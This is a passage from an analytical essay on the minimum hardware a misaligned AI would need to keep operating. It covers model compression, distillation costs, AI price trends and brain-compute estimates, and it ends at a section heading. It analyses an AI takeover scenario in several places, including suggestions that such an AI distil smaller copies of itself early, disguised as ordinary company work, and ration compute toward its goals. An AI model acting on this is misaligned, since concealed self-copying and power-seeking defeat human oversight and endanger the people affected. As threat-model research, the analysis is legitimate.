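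Below three bits, quality often falls sharply. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Mixtral, a model from 2023, takes up 96.8 gigabytes at 16 bits and averages 72.7% on eight standard tests. At 3 bits it takes up 19.3 gigabytes and averages 70.9%, but at 2 bits it takes up 13.1 gigabytes and averages 58.7%. Giving more bits to the most sensitive parts raises the 2-bit average to 62.6%. Very large models may tolerate low precision better, at least with newer methods. Lee and colleagues found that a version of Kimi-K2.5 with about 2.1 bits for most of its weights kept 94% of its average score on a similar set of fairly easy tests.

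Quantization can therefore cut a 16-bit model's memory use four- or fivefold with little loss in quality, and perhaps sevenfold with a noticeable loss. It does not always save as much time. *Not All Bits Are Equal* found that 8-bit and 16-bit models balanced accuracy and speed better than 4-bit models.

### Pruning and mixture-of-experts models

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the model's output on sample text. Removing a fraction p of the weights should reduce memory by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so removing half should halve it. But when the removed weights are scattered, recording their positions also takes memory, and chips can skip them efficiently only if they follow a regular pattern, such as four zeros in every eight weights.

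For an ordinary model, pruning usually sacrifices more performance than quantization for the memory it saves. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared several methods on the same models. After one popular pruning method removed half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests, and its accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 77% to 19%. Quantizing to four bits saves more memory, yet the quantized versions kept over 99% of the knowledge score and 81 to 87% of the reasoning score. Using reasoning examples to choose which weights to delete improved the reasoning of pruned models by up to half, but a large gap remained.

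Mixture-of-experts models are a more promising target. In these models, a small part of the network called the router selects a few blocks, or experts, to process each token. Kimi-K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so it needs about as much arithmetic as a model one-thirtieth its size. But like Mixtral, it has to keep all its experts in memory. To save memory too, a developer has to delete some experts.

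*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model with 256 experts in each layer. The removed experts were chosen for their low importance to coding. The model's score stayed at about 89% on one programming test and fell from 77% to 73% on a broader one. Most of the damage was to other abilities, and perplexity on general conversation rose from 5.2 to 12.0. With only a quarter of the experts left, the score on the first programming test dropped to 79%.

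The results depended heavily on which experts were removed. The selection method that worked best on Qwen3.6 lowered the score of Google's Gemma 4 by more than 16 points. When Jha removed experts at random, the smaller Qwen model solved only 31% of the problems in the first test, yet it had a lower perplexity on code than the intact model. Scaling laws that predict loss could completely miss this kind of failure. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) reports that selection methods based on how experts work together have their clearest advantage on long coding tasks, where they beat a leading simpler method by 2.8 points on average after removing 40 to 50% of the experts.

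Jha also compared pruning with quantization at equal memory. When there was enough memory for a 3-bit version of the full model, that version did at least as well as a pruned model. With less memory, a pruned model at four or five bits did better on the first programming test than the full model at two bits. Jha recommends quantizing down to three bits before pruning.

A specialist model would not be enough for an AI that has to deal with people, power plants and factories. But the AI could keep the deleted experts on ordinary disks and load a different specialist for each kind of work. That would be slower and clumsier than running the full model, but disks are cheaper and easier to replace than AI chips.

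### Distillation

When one language model learns from another, both read the same text. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

$$L_{\text{KD}} = -\tau^2 \sum_a p_T(a) \log p_S(a)$$

The sum runs over all tokens a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. The temperature τ controls how much the program flattens both sets of probabilities before comparing them. If τ is 1, and the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.89. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly. In ordinary training, the student would see only the one word that came next, not the teacher's probabilities.

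In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to it, so its training covers its own mistakes. DeepSeek-AI used this method to merge several specialist models, including ones for mathematics and coding, into one.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran a large controlled study of when distillation is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted this law for the student's loss:

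$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, D_S is the number of tokens the student is trained on, and L̃_S is the loss the student would reach without a teacher. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more tokens. The factors before it grow as the teacher becomes more capable relative to the student.

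In this law, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, but beyond that it produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. An AI with a trillion parameters might therefore be a poor direct teacher for a very small model, though it could perhaps train a medium-sized model first and use that as the teacher.

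They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data and compute. Distillation approaches the best loss that a model of a given size can reach with less data and compute, but it does not improve on that loss. So the limit from the previous section applies here too. With the constants from DeepMind's study, a model with about 30 billion parameters could match a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens only if it had unlimited data. The student in the table would therefore be right at the limit, assuming that the original uses all its weights for every token. Better methods can move the limit, which is partly how small new models match large older ones.

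Loss does not fully measure a model's usefulness, because a small model can make up for some of its weakness by thinking for longer. *DeepSeek-V4* compares models of 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. The smaller one reaches comparable results on reasoning tests if it produces more intermediate text, but it does worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with software tools. An AI that relied on this would save memory but do more arithmetic per answer.

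Distilled models that need less compute lose more of the original model's ability. Von Rad and colleagues tested two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Nvidia had cut to half size and then distilled. The version that was better at reasoning kept 95% of the original's knowledge score, 61% of its reasoning score and 45% of its instruction-following score. Some of this loss could come from how the model was trained rather than its smaller size, since models learn to follow instructions mainly in the later stages of training. Still, halving the model this way lowered its scores far more than storing the full-size model in a quarter of the memory.

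### Losses that an average score can hide

Most papers on compression report average scores on short questions, which an AI trying to hold power would rarely face. It would have to work for long periods, keep track of a lot of information, and avoid mistakes it could not undo.

Long texts are a known weak point for quantized models. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families on 9,700 examples. Their 8-bit versions lost less than one point on average. The 4-bit versions lost between 1.8 and 6.9 points, depending on the method, and the losses grew with the length of the text. In the worst case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 59 points on a multilingual test of finding facts in long texts. But the same method caused no loss in a Qwen model of similar size. An AI could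 probably avoid the worst of these losses by trying several methods and testing each one on long texts.

Quantization can also cause damage that a model's final score on agent tasks doesn't show. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models acted as customer-service agents that looked up records and changed settings through software tools. When Gemma 4 was quantized to four bits, its completion rate on the telecom tasks fell from 66.7% to 65.4%, a difference within the noise. But the share of its actions that called a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The final score hardly moved because the test allows ten failed actions per task and the model usually recovered. With a limit of two, the gap between the versions would have been about 17 points.

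Almost all the errors were of kinds that the original model already made, but they were more frequent. The increase was significant in two of the ten combinations of model and task area. Qwen3.6, which rarely made such errors at full precision, showed no significant increase, and error rates in the telecom tasks did not rise at 8 bits for any model. Reducing precision can therefore make a model less reliable, but this harm is avoidable. In the case where the score fell, an instruction to diagnose and repair each failed action recovered the loss.

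Mehboob and colleagues found a similar shift in coding agents. Four-bit versions of four models showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy on competition problems, but one small model's first-attempt successes fell from 17 to 0, while its successes after running and revising its code rose from 10 to 25. These counts are small, and the largest model's score fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, which was close to statistically significant. None of the models solved any of the hard problems, so the experiment cannot show how quantization affects a strong model at the limit of its ability.

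A model can make up for some of the damage from compression by checking its work. In Jha's study, a 2-bit version of Qwen3.6 trailed the 8-bit version when each had a single attempt. After one chance to repair failed programs using the test results, the 2-bit version solved 86.0% of the problems, against 85.8% for the 8-bit version, with about a third of the memory. The extra errors would hurt performance more in sabotage, persuasion or running a chemical plant, which often don't provide the quick feedback that software does.

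There is less evidence on how compression affects rare knowledge. Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit models lost the most accuracy, up to 3.7 points, when writing about very famous people. The original models already did badly on obscure people, so their accuracy there had less room to fall. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports modest losses of factual recall, with larger losses in smaller models. Even uncompressed models have trouble recalling rare facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has stored 94.5% of the rare facts in the paper's test and 99.5% of the popular ones, but the gap in recall is far larger. Heavy distillation threatens knowledge more than quantization does, because it leaves fewer parameters and each can store only a limited amount. An AI could keep reference texts on disk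 to replace some of what it lost.

The results on reliability are mixed. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured how well their uncertainty distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Medium-sized models at four bits did best, and quantization made models more robust to typing errors. These were question-answering tests, so the results do not contradict the findings on agents.

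Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and it is uncertain how well their results carry over. Kumar's formula predicts that larger models should lose less performance, but *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a larger model lost more. The researchers disabled the parts of a model that look up a name mentioned earlier in a sentence, and adjusted the damage to be equally severe in models of different sizes. Other parts compensated completely in a 410-million-parameter model, but about three-quarters of the damage reached the output in a 12-billion-parameter model. Crudely quantizing the same parts produced the same pattern. However, the researchers targeted one mechanism, and good quantization methods try to spare the most important weights. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models lose more overall,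 but it is a reason to test them directly.

### Why the savings do not multiply

The 133-fold saving in the table comes from multiplying a 33-fold cut in parameters by a fourfold cut in bits per parameter. This is correct for memory alone but too optimistic for memory at a given level of ability, because the methods partly depend on the same spare capacity. A large model tolerates rounding and deletion because it has more weights than it needs, and a well-trained small model has fewer to spare. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) treats both low precision and sparsity as reductions in effective size, so each further step starts from a smaller effective size. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, quantizing both the weights and the intermediate results to four bits lowered the scores of models with 1.5 and 7 billion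 parameters by more than 10 points, and larger models lost less.

Lee and colleagues combined pruning and quantization in a very large model, Kimi-K2.5. They deleted half the weights in the model's experts and stored the rest at four bits. This reduced the average from 4.5 to 2.75 bits per expert weight. The saving was 39%, less than the 50% one might expect, because recording which weights were deleted also takes up space. The compressed model kept 96% of its score on general tests but lost much more on harder problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 84.7% on a mathematics competition and from 89.5% to 76.5% on graduate-level science questions. Some older methods did far worse. With one, the model solved only 7% of the competition problems and usually kept generating text until it hit the length limit.

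How much a model can still be shrunk also depends on its starting precision. Moonshot AI released Kimi-K2.5 with 4-bit weights, and DeepSeek-AI trained V4's experts to run at four bits. An AI built like these already has the fourfold reduction from 16 bits. Going from four bits to two or three, and perhaps removing some experts, might together shrink it by about another factor of two before performance on hard tasks drops badly. Any much larger reduction would have to come from distillation or better methods.

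### The compute that distillation takes

Quantizing a finished model takes only a few GPU-hours, so an AI could still do it after most of its chips had failed. Small repairs also take little compute. Jha took the Qwen3.6 model with three-quarters of its experts missing and trained it on answers from the intact model. This took under three hours on one desktop machine and recovered about half of the lost accuracy on one programming test and a quarter on another.

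Distilling a strong general model takes far more. Busbridge and colleagues count the cost of training the student, running the teacher over the same text and, if necessary, training the teacher first. For an AI that serves as its own teacher, the cost is roughly:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S$$

Here N_T is the number of parameters that the teacher uses for each token. Suppose that a model like Kimi-K2.5, which uses 32 billion, teaches a 30-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and running the teacher adds 0.6 × 10²³. A thousand H100s at 40% utilization would finish in about a week, while twenty would need about a year. If the teacher used all of its trillion parameters for every token, the total would be nine times as high, and twenty chips would need more than eight years. These figures exclude reinforcement learning and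 other later training.

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gave a better result than distillation for the same compute if that compute included training a new teacher for a single student. When a teacher already existed, distillation was better up to an amount of compute that grew with the size of the student. Storing the teacher's outputs further reduces the compute needed if several students learn from them.

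An AI that expected a shortage of chips would therefore do best to distil early, while it still had a large cluster and its full-sized model running. It could make students of several sizes and store them until it needed them, since even the 30-billion-parameter one takes up only 15 gigabytes. Companies already distil their models to save money, so this might look like ordinary work. If it waited until it had only a few dozen chips, it could still quantize and prune itself, but making a good small successor might take longer than the remaining chips would last.

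## Market records of the cost of a fixed level of performance

Compression experiments start from one finished model, while market prices reflect everything developers do to deliver the same level of performance at a lower price, including training new small models from scratch. Market prices cover the leading companies' products as well as research models.

### The price of a test score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each date, it uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches the score. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), reports falls of 7- to 10-fold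 a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on maths problems. It also cites coarser evidence that suggests a similar rate back to late 2021.

Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. This is an unusually favourable case, since at the average rate the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

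Much of the saving probably came from shorter answers. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Luna's standard price as $6 per million output tokens. At that price, four hundredths of a cent buys at most 67 tokens, or about 50 words, even if the question is free. Luna must therefore have answered with almost no written reasoning, whereas OpenAI designed the o3 models to reason at length. An AI that needs fewer tokens per answer can do more work on the same chips, but it still needs as much memory to hold its weights.

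The cost of a given level of performance also falls more slowly as that level ages. When the level is new, its cost drops by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors force the price down. If so, part of the early fall is lost profit and isn't evidence that the same performance needs fewer chips. The slowdown could also occur because developers find the easiest savings first.

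The slower rate is probably more relevant for an AI that has to preserve its present skill for years. If the decline kept slowing as it did over those two years, with its logarithmic rate halving about every 16 months, a two-year-old level of performance would become only about 20 times cheaper, however long buyers waited. Roodman and Bye make no such forecast, and two years of slowing isn't enough to establish where the price would level off. But it would be a mistake to apply the 13-fold average to the same level of skill for a decade.

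### How much of the fall comes from software

A seller can cut its price because its software has improved, new chips do more per dollar, competition has reduced its profit, or investors are covering larger losses. An AI without new chips would benefit only from the software improvements.

Cheaper chips explain a modest share of the fall in cost. Roodman and Bye say that the cost of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing rates on a logarithmic scale, the price of compute has fallen by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Dividing the 13-fold annual fall by 1.5 leaves a factor of eight or nine.

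Profit margins can't explain much of the long-run trend either. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses in a footnote that OpenAI sells access to its GPT models at a 50% gross margin, while Moonshot AI sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. Giving up a 50% margin would halve the price, but only once, while a price that falls 13-fold every year falls about 2,200-fold in three years. Margins matter more just after a new level of performance appears, when there may be only one seller.

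Subsidies have a similar effect. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies lose a lot of money, so investors are partly funding the fall in prices. A subsidy that covers a constant share of the cost keeps every price below cost but doesn't change how quickly prices fall. Subsidies would produce the trend only if they covered a larger share each year. That could account for part of the fall, but companies don't publish the figures that would show how much.

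Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the software part. (Gundlach also led the retraining experiments on LSTMs and transformers.) They combined archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the price of running the whole test. They then fitted this equation:

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{S}{1-S} + \beta_2 t$$

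S is the model's score as a fraction and t is time. The second term adjusts for the usually higher price of better models, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

For the remaining models, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of the hardware. When they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, a decline of about 3-fold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. A 3-fold gain would let an AI keep working at the same rate after losing two-thirds of its chips, if it could find and apply the gain itself.

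The 3-fold figure is best treated as rough, and possibly generous for an AI in this position. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with an energy-efficiency study that found a 3.1-fold gain from better models, with hardware held constant. But that gain covers the two years from 2023 to 2025, so it comes to about 1.8-fold a year.

Adjusting for hardware is also difficult, because arithmetic speed leaves out memory and communication between chips. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which takes account of both, puts the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The gap suggests that each unit of arithmetic on the newer stock of chips supports about 1.8 times as much agent work. Researchers who adjust only for the price per FLOP will credit that improvement to software, even though an AI with old chips would not benefit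 from it.

Low prices also depend on serving many users at once. Epoch AI calculates that when a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips runs Kimi K2.6 on fairly short texts, adding users raises its throughput up to about 870 simultaneous users, because each read of the weights serves all of them. A seller with millions of customers can keep such a rack full. An AI running many copies of itself could do the same, but one running only a few would use far more hardware per copy than the market price implies.

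The cost of answering a question also excludes the compute that went into training the cheaper model. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. The price series, like the training studies, therefore can't show how quickly an AI with a shrinking stock of chips would find the same savings.

The yearly average also hides large differences between skill levels. In Gundlach's data, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In the middle band, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while that of open-weight models did not, which looks more like the effect of competition than of better technology. The dataset has only 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and that is too few to rule out no progress.

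In an earlier analysis, from 2025, Epoch AI estimated that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, a still wider range, and warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they include the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models produce. Epoch AI measured the price per token.

### Why the price per token falls more slowly

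Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reaches a much lower rate than Roodman by asking a different question. Official statisticians usually follow the price of the same product from month to month. In AI, that misses most of the change, since an old model's price barely moves while a better one appears beside it at about the same price. Zhu therefore combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each model and estimated how the price of a given capability changed:

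$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

Here p is the posted price per token of model e in month t, θ is the model's capability, and ε is the part of the price that the equation doesn't explain. The month effects δ track the price of constant capability, which fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of unchanged models fell by only 7% a year. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so all of the fall in the price of constant capability came from better models. That price fell in steps, in the months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and it did not fall between January and July 2026.

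A 40% fall is a factor of only 1.7 a year. It is far below 13 partly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach each score. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, and even that fell only about 2.3-fold a year.

Whether cost is measured per question or per token probably matters more. If a new model answers a question in 60 tokens and an old one needed 20,000, the cost per question falls more than 300-fold even if the price per token stays the same. Roodman's measure includes that saving, but Zhu's does not. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* finds the same slow decline in price per token over a longer period. OpenAI's input price fell from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for Luna in 2026, roughly halving each year.

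Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task. The first version of the paper reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. That would have seriously challenged Roodman's result, but Zhu withdrew the finding in a November revision. The available token counts all date from July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied them to earlier months as well. The revised paper calculates the trend in three ways. Two show a rise and one shows a fall, but none can rule out the opposite. The per-task data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study. Zhu concludes that these data cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

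The worry behind the withdrawn finding is still reasonable. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning models may produce orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary ones on the same benchmark. The extra tokens helped more on problems that require step-by-step inference than on tests of recall. A buyer who always switches to the newest reasoning model could easily pay more per task each year. But the answers would also be better, so the price of an answer of the same quality as before may still be falling.

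Epoch AI argues on these grounds that long reasoning may not remain a burden. Developers first get a model to perform a new skill by letting it reason at length, and later models need less reasoning to perform it.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

Small models give more direct evidence about memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74%. The two were also one point apart on an index that combines several tests.

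According to a newer Epoch AI estimate, which covers models of any size, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate was 5 to 22 months. However, some leading open-weight models now have a trillion parameters and need a server full of chips, so the shorter gap doesn't show that models that run on a gaming card have caught up to the same degree.

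A lag of 6 to 12 months also does not mean that any given AI could move onto a gaming card within a year. Different companies trained the small models, using large clusters and often text from larger models. DeepSeek, for instance, made one of the 32-billion-parameter models in Epoch AI's data by training an existing small model on the output of its much larger R1. A misaligned AI would need enough chips to do the same.

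The "densing law" is an attempt to measure the same trend as a rate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as:

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

A model's density is N_eff divided by N, where N is its actual number of parameters and N_eff is the number that a model from a fixed reference family would need for the same benchmark performance. N_eff is estimated by fitting one curve from model size to loss and another from loss to test score, then working backwards from the model's score to a size. If an 8-billion-parameter model does as well as a 24-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3. Among open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, which is nearly 11-fold growth a year.

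Taken literally, this would reduce a trillion-parameter model to about 9 billion parameters in two years. One historical comparison shows a similar proportional reduction. Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters, scored over 60% on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini also scored over 60% with 3.8 billion parameters, 142 times fewer.

But PaLM was easy to match with a smaller model. Google trained it before DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers were building models too large for their training data, so many of its parameters contributed little. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, only 18 times as many as Phi-3-mini. Developers can't repeat the saving from correcting that mistake. A new AI trained for longer and on better data would probably be harder to shrink by the same factor.

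The densing law also seems to conflict with the earlier analysis by Ho and colleagues, who attributed very little progress to better use of parameters. But their data ended in 2023, and they measured loss, which is much less sensitive to better training data than test scores are. So the law is decent evidence that small models have become much better at the skills in the tests, but weaker evidence that everything in a large model will fit into a small one.

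### What a matched score leaves out

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models may tune them to particular benchmarks, which would make the true lag longer than the scores suggest. A likely example in its data is Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter Microsoft model from December 2024. Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, above the 54% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from six months earlier. But on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, Phi-4 had 1,258 points and Claude had 1,340. Phi-4 also ranked below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had scored only 31% on GPQA. Votes partly reflect style, so they don't measure ability cleanly either, but an 82-point gap suggests that Phi-4 and Claude were not equivalent.

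Luna is uneven in the same way. It costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares the two on 23 benchmarks, of which Luna wins 9 and loses 14. On a test of recall from long texts, Luna scores 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scores 81.5%. That weakness would be a serious problem for an AI managing a factory or a long campaign of deception. Yet Luna scores about 93% on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 75% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 a year earlier.

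Some benchmark answers may also have leaked into training data, which would make progress look faster than it was. Zhu tested nine of the ten older benchmarks that link early and recent models on a common scale, and six showed patterns consistent with leakage. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them. In the version of the index that ignores measurement error, the annual fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%. In the version that Zhu had chosen in advance, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Models released in different years may differ in other ways that produce the same pattern, so leakage is only suspected.

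Tests with short, checkable answers leave out much of the cost of real work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed to failed attempts, checking, and the person who approves the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including the two that lead its capability index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. No comparable record exists of what such work has cost over time. For an AI that must run power plants or negotiate with governments, that record would be more informative than any price for answering exam questions.

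### Rising demand for chips

Total chip use has grown quickly even as each answer has become cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens AI companies process is growing about 10-fold a year.

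If chips were equally busy throughout, those two rates would require the average compute used per token to fall about 3-fold a year. This matches Gundlach's estimate of software progress, but the check is loose because companies may have had idle chips at the start, and nobody outside them knows how many of the tokens come from small models.

Some of this growth reflects what new skills require, but it doesn't show that capable AI needs ever more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, even as the price of any given score fell sharply, because developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks when users spend more on running them. An AI trying to stay at the frontier would face the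 same pressure to spend more.

However, much of the growth reflects what people choose to buy. Google adds AI summaries to its searches. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 700 million each, including the text the models read. Epoch AI notes that efficiency pushes demand both down and up. Smaller models can replace large ones for existing tasks, but lower costs also make new tasks worth doing. Economists call the second effect a rebound, and it can raise total consumption even when each use needs less, as happened with coal after steam engines improved.

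The companies' behaviour during shortages suggests that some of this use is optional. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours in 2026 and lowered a default setting for how its coding tool thinks. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. Customers complained, but both companies kept their most valuable services going. An AI with too few chips could ration its computing more strictly, since it would have no customers to please and could drop any work that didn't serve its goals.

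How far a misaligned AI could cut its token use depends on its goal. Keeping one copy running would take a tiny fraction of the tokens used today. Governing a hostile population might take a great many, because the AI would have to watch people, direct them and replace some of their work. We can't estimate how many from present demand, which comes from an economy in which people still do most jobs.

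## Theoretical estimates of the least hardware a capable AI needs

Falling prices show how much developers have saved so far, but not the limit to those savings. If a given level of ability needs some minimum of hardware whatever the software, an AI that keeps losing chips will eventually drop below that minimum. Nobody knows how to calculate this hardware floor. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), contrasts AI with uranium, which people can handle safely because a field of engineering studies when a chain reaction could start. For AI, according to the post, it is nearly certain only that a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is too weak to be dangerous and that any of the world's ten largest supercomputers is powerful enough. These two bounds are more than ten orders of magnitude apart.

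Most attempts to narrow that range start from the human brain.

### How much the brain computes

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 can draw 700, so general intelligence doesn't require large amounts of power. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI has a lot of room to become more efficient, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person only as much as a large light bulb. This comparison probably exaggerates the room, because a data centre may be serving millions of people at once. Some of the brain's advantage also comes from its physical design. Synapses, the connections between neurons, both store information and compute with it, whereas a GPU has to keep moving numbers between its memory and its arithmetic units, whatever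 software it runs.

For an AI short of chips, how much the brain computes therefore matters more than how much power it uses. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises an investigation for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so if the lower figure is right, one chip has enough arithmetic speed for a human-level mind.

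Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals passing between neurons. A neuron sends out electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses:

$$\text{FLOP per second} \approx \text{synapses} \times \text{spikes per second} \times \text{FLOP per spike}$$

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second. One operation might be enough to represent a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, but Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complex. Multiplying these figures gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for signals between neurons. Calculating when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires, at 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron, gives the same range. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within it too, and doubts that the brain's other chemical signals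 would add much, since most are slower or less precise. The range is equivalent to between a hundredth of an H100 and 100 H100s.

His other methods give a wider range of estimates. One starts with a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs about 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though they may do far more arithmetic than the task needs. Another method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. He only briefly discusses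 a fourth method, based on how much information the brain moves around.

All of these estimate how much computation is enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to build one, but a better engineer might need far fewer. A capable AI could therefore need much less computation than the brain performs. Evolution was limited to slow cells in a small skull, and it did not select for the ability to do physics or write code.

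Chess suggests that an AI can outperform people at a task with far less hardware than a human brain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has remarked that playing chess far better than people takes much less than an insect's brain, and this seems to be right. Superhuman chess probably fits in a network with under 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. People presumably use their brains more efficiently for science than for chess, but nobody knows how much more efficiently.

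### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

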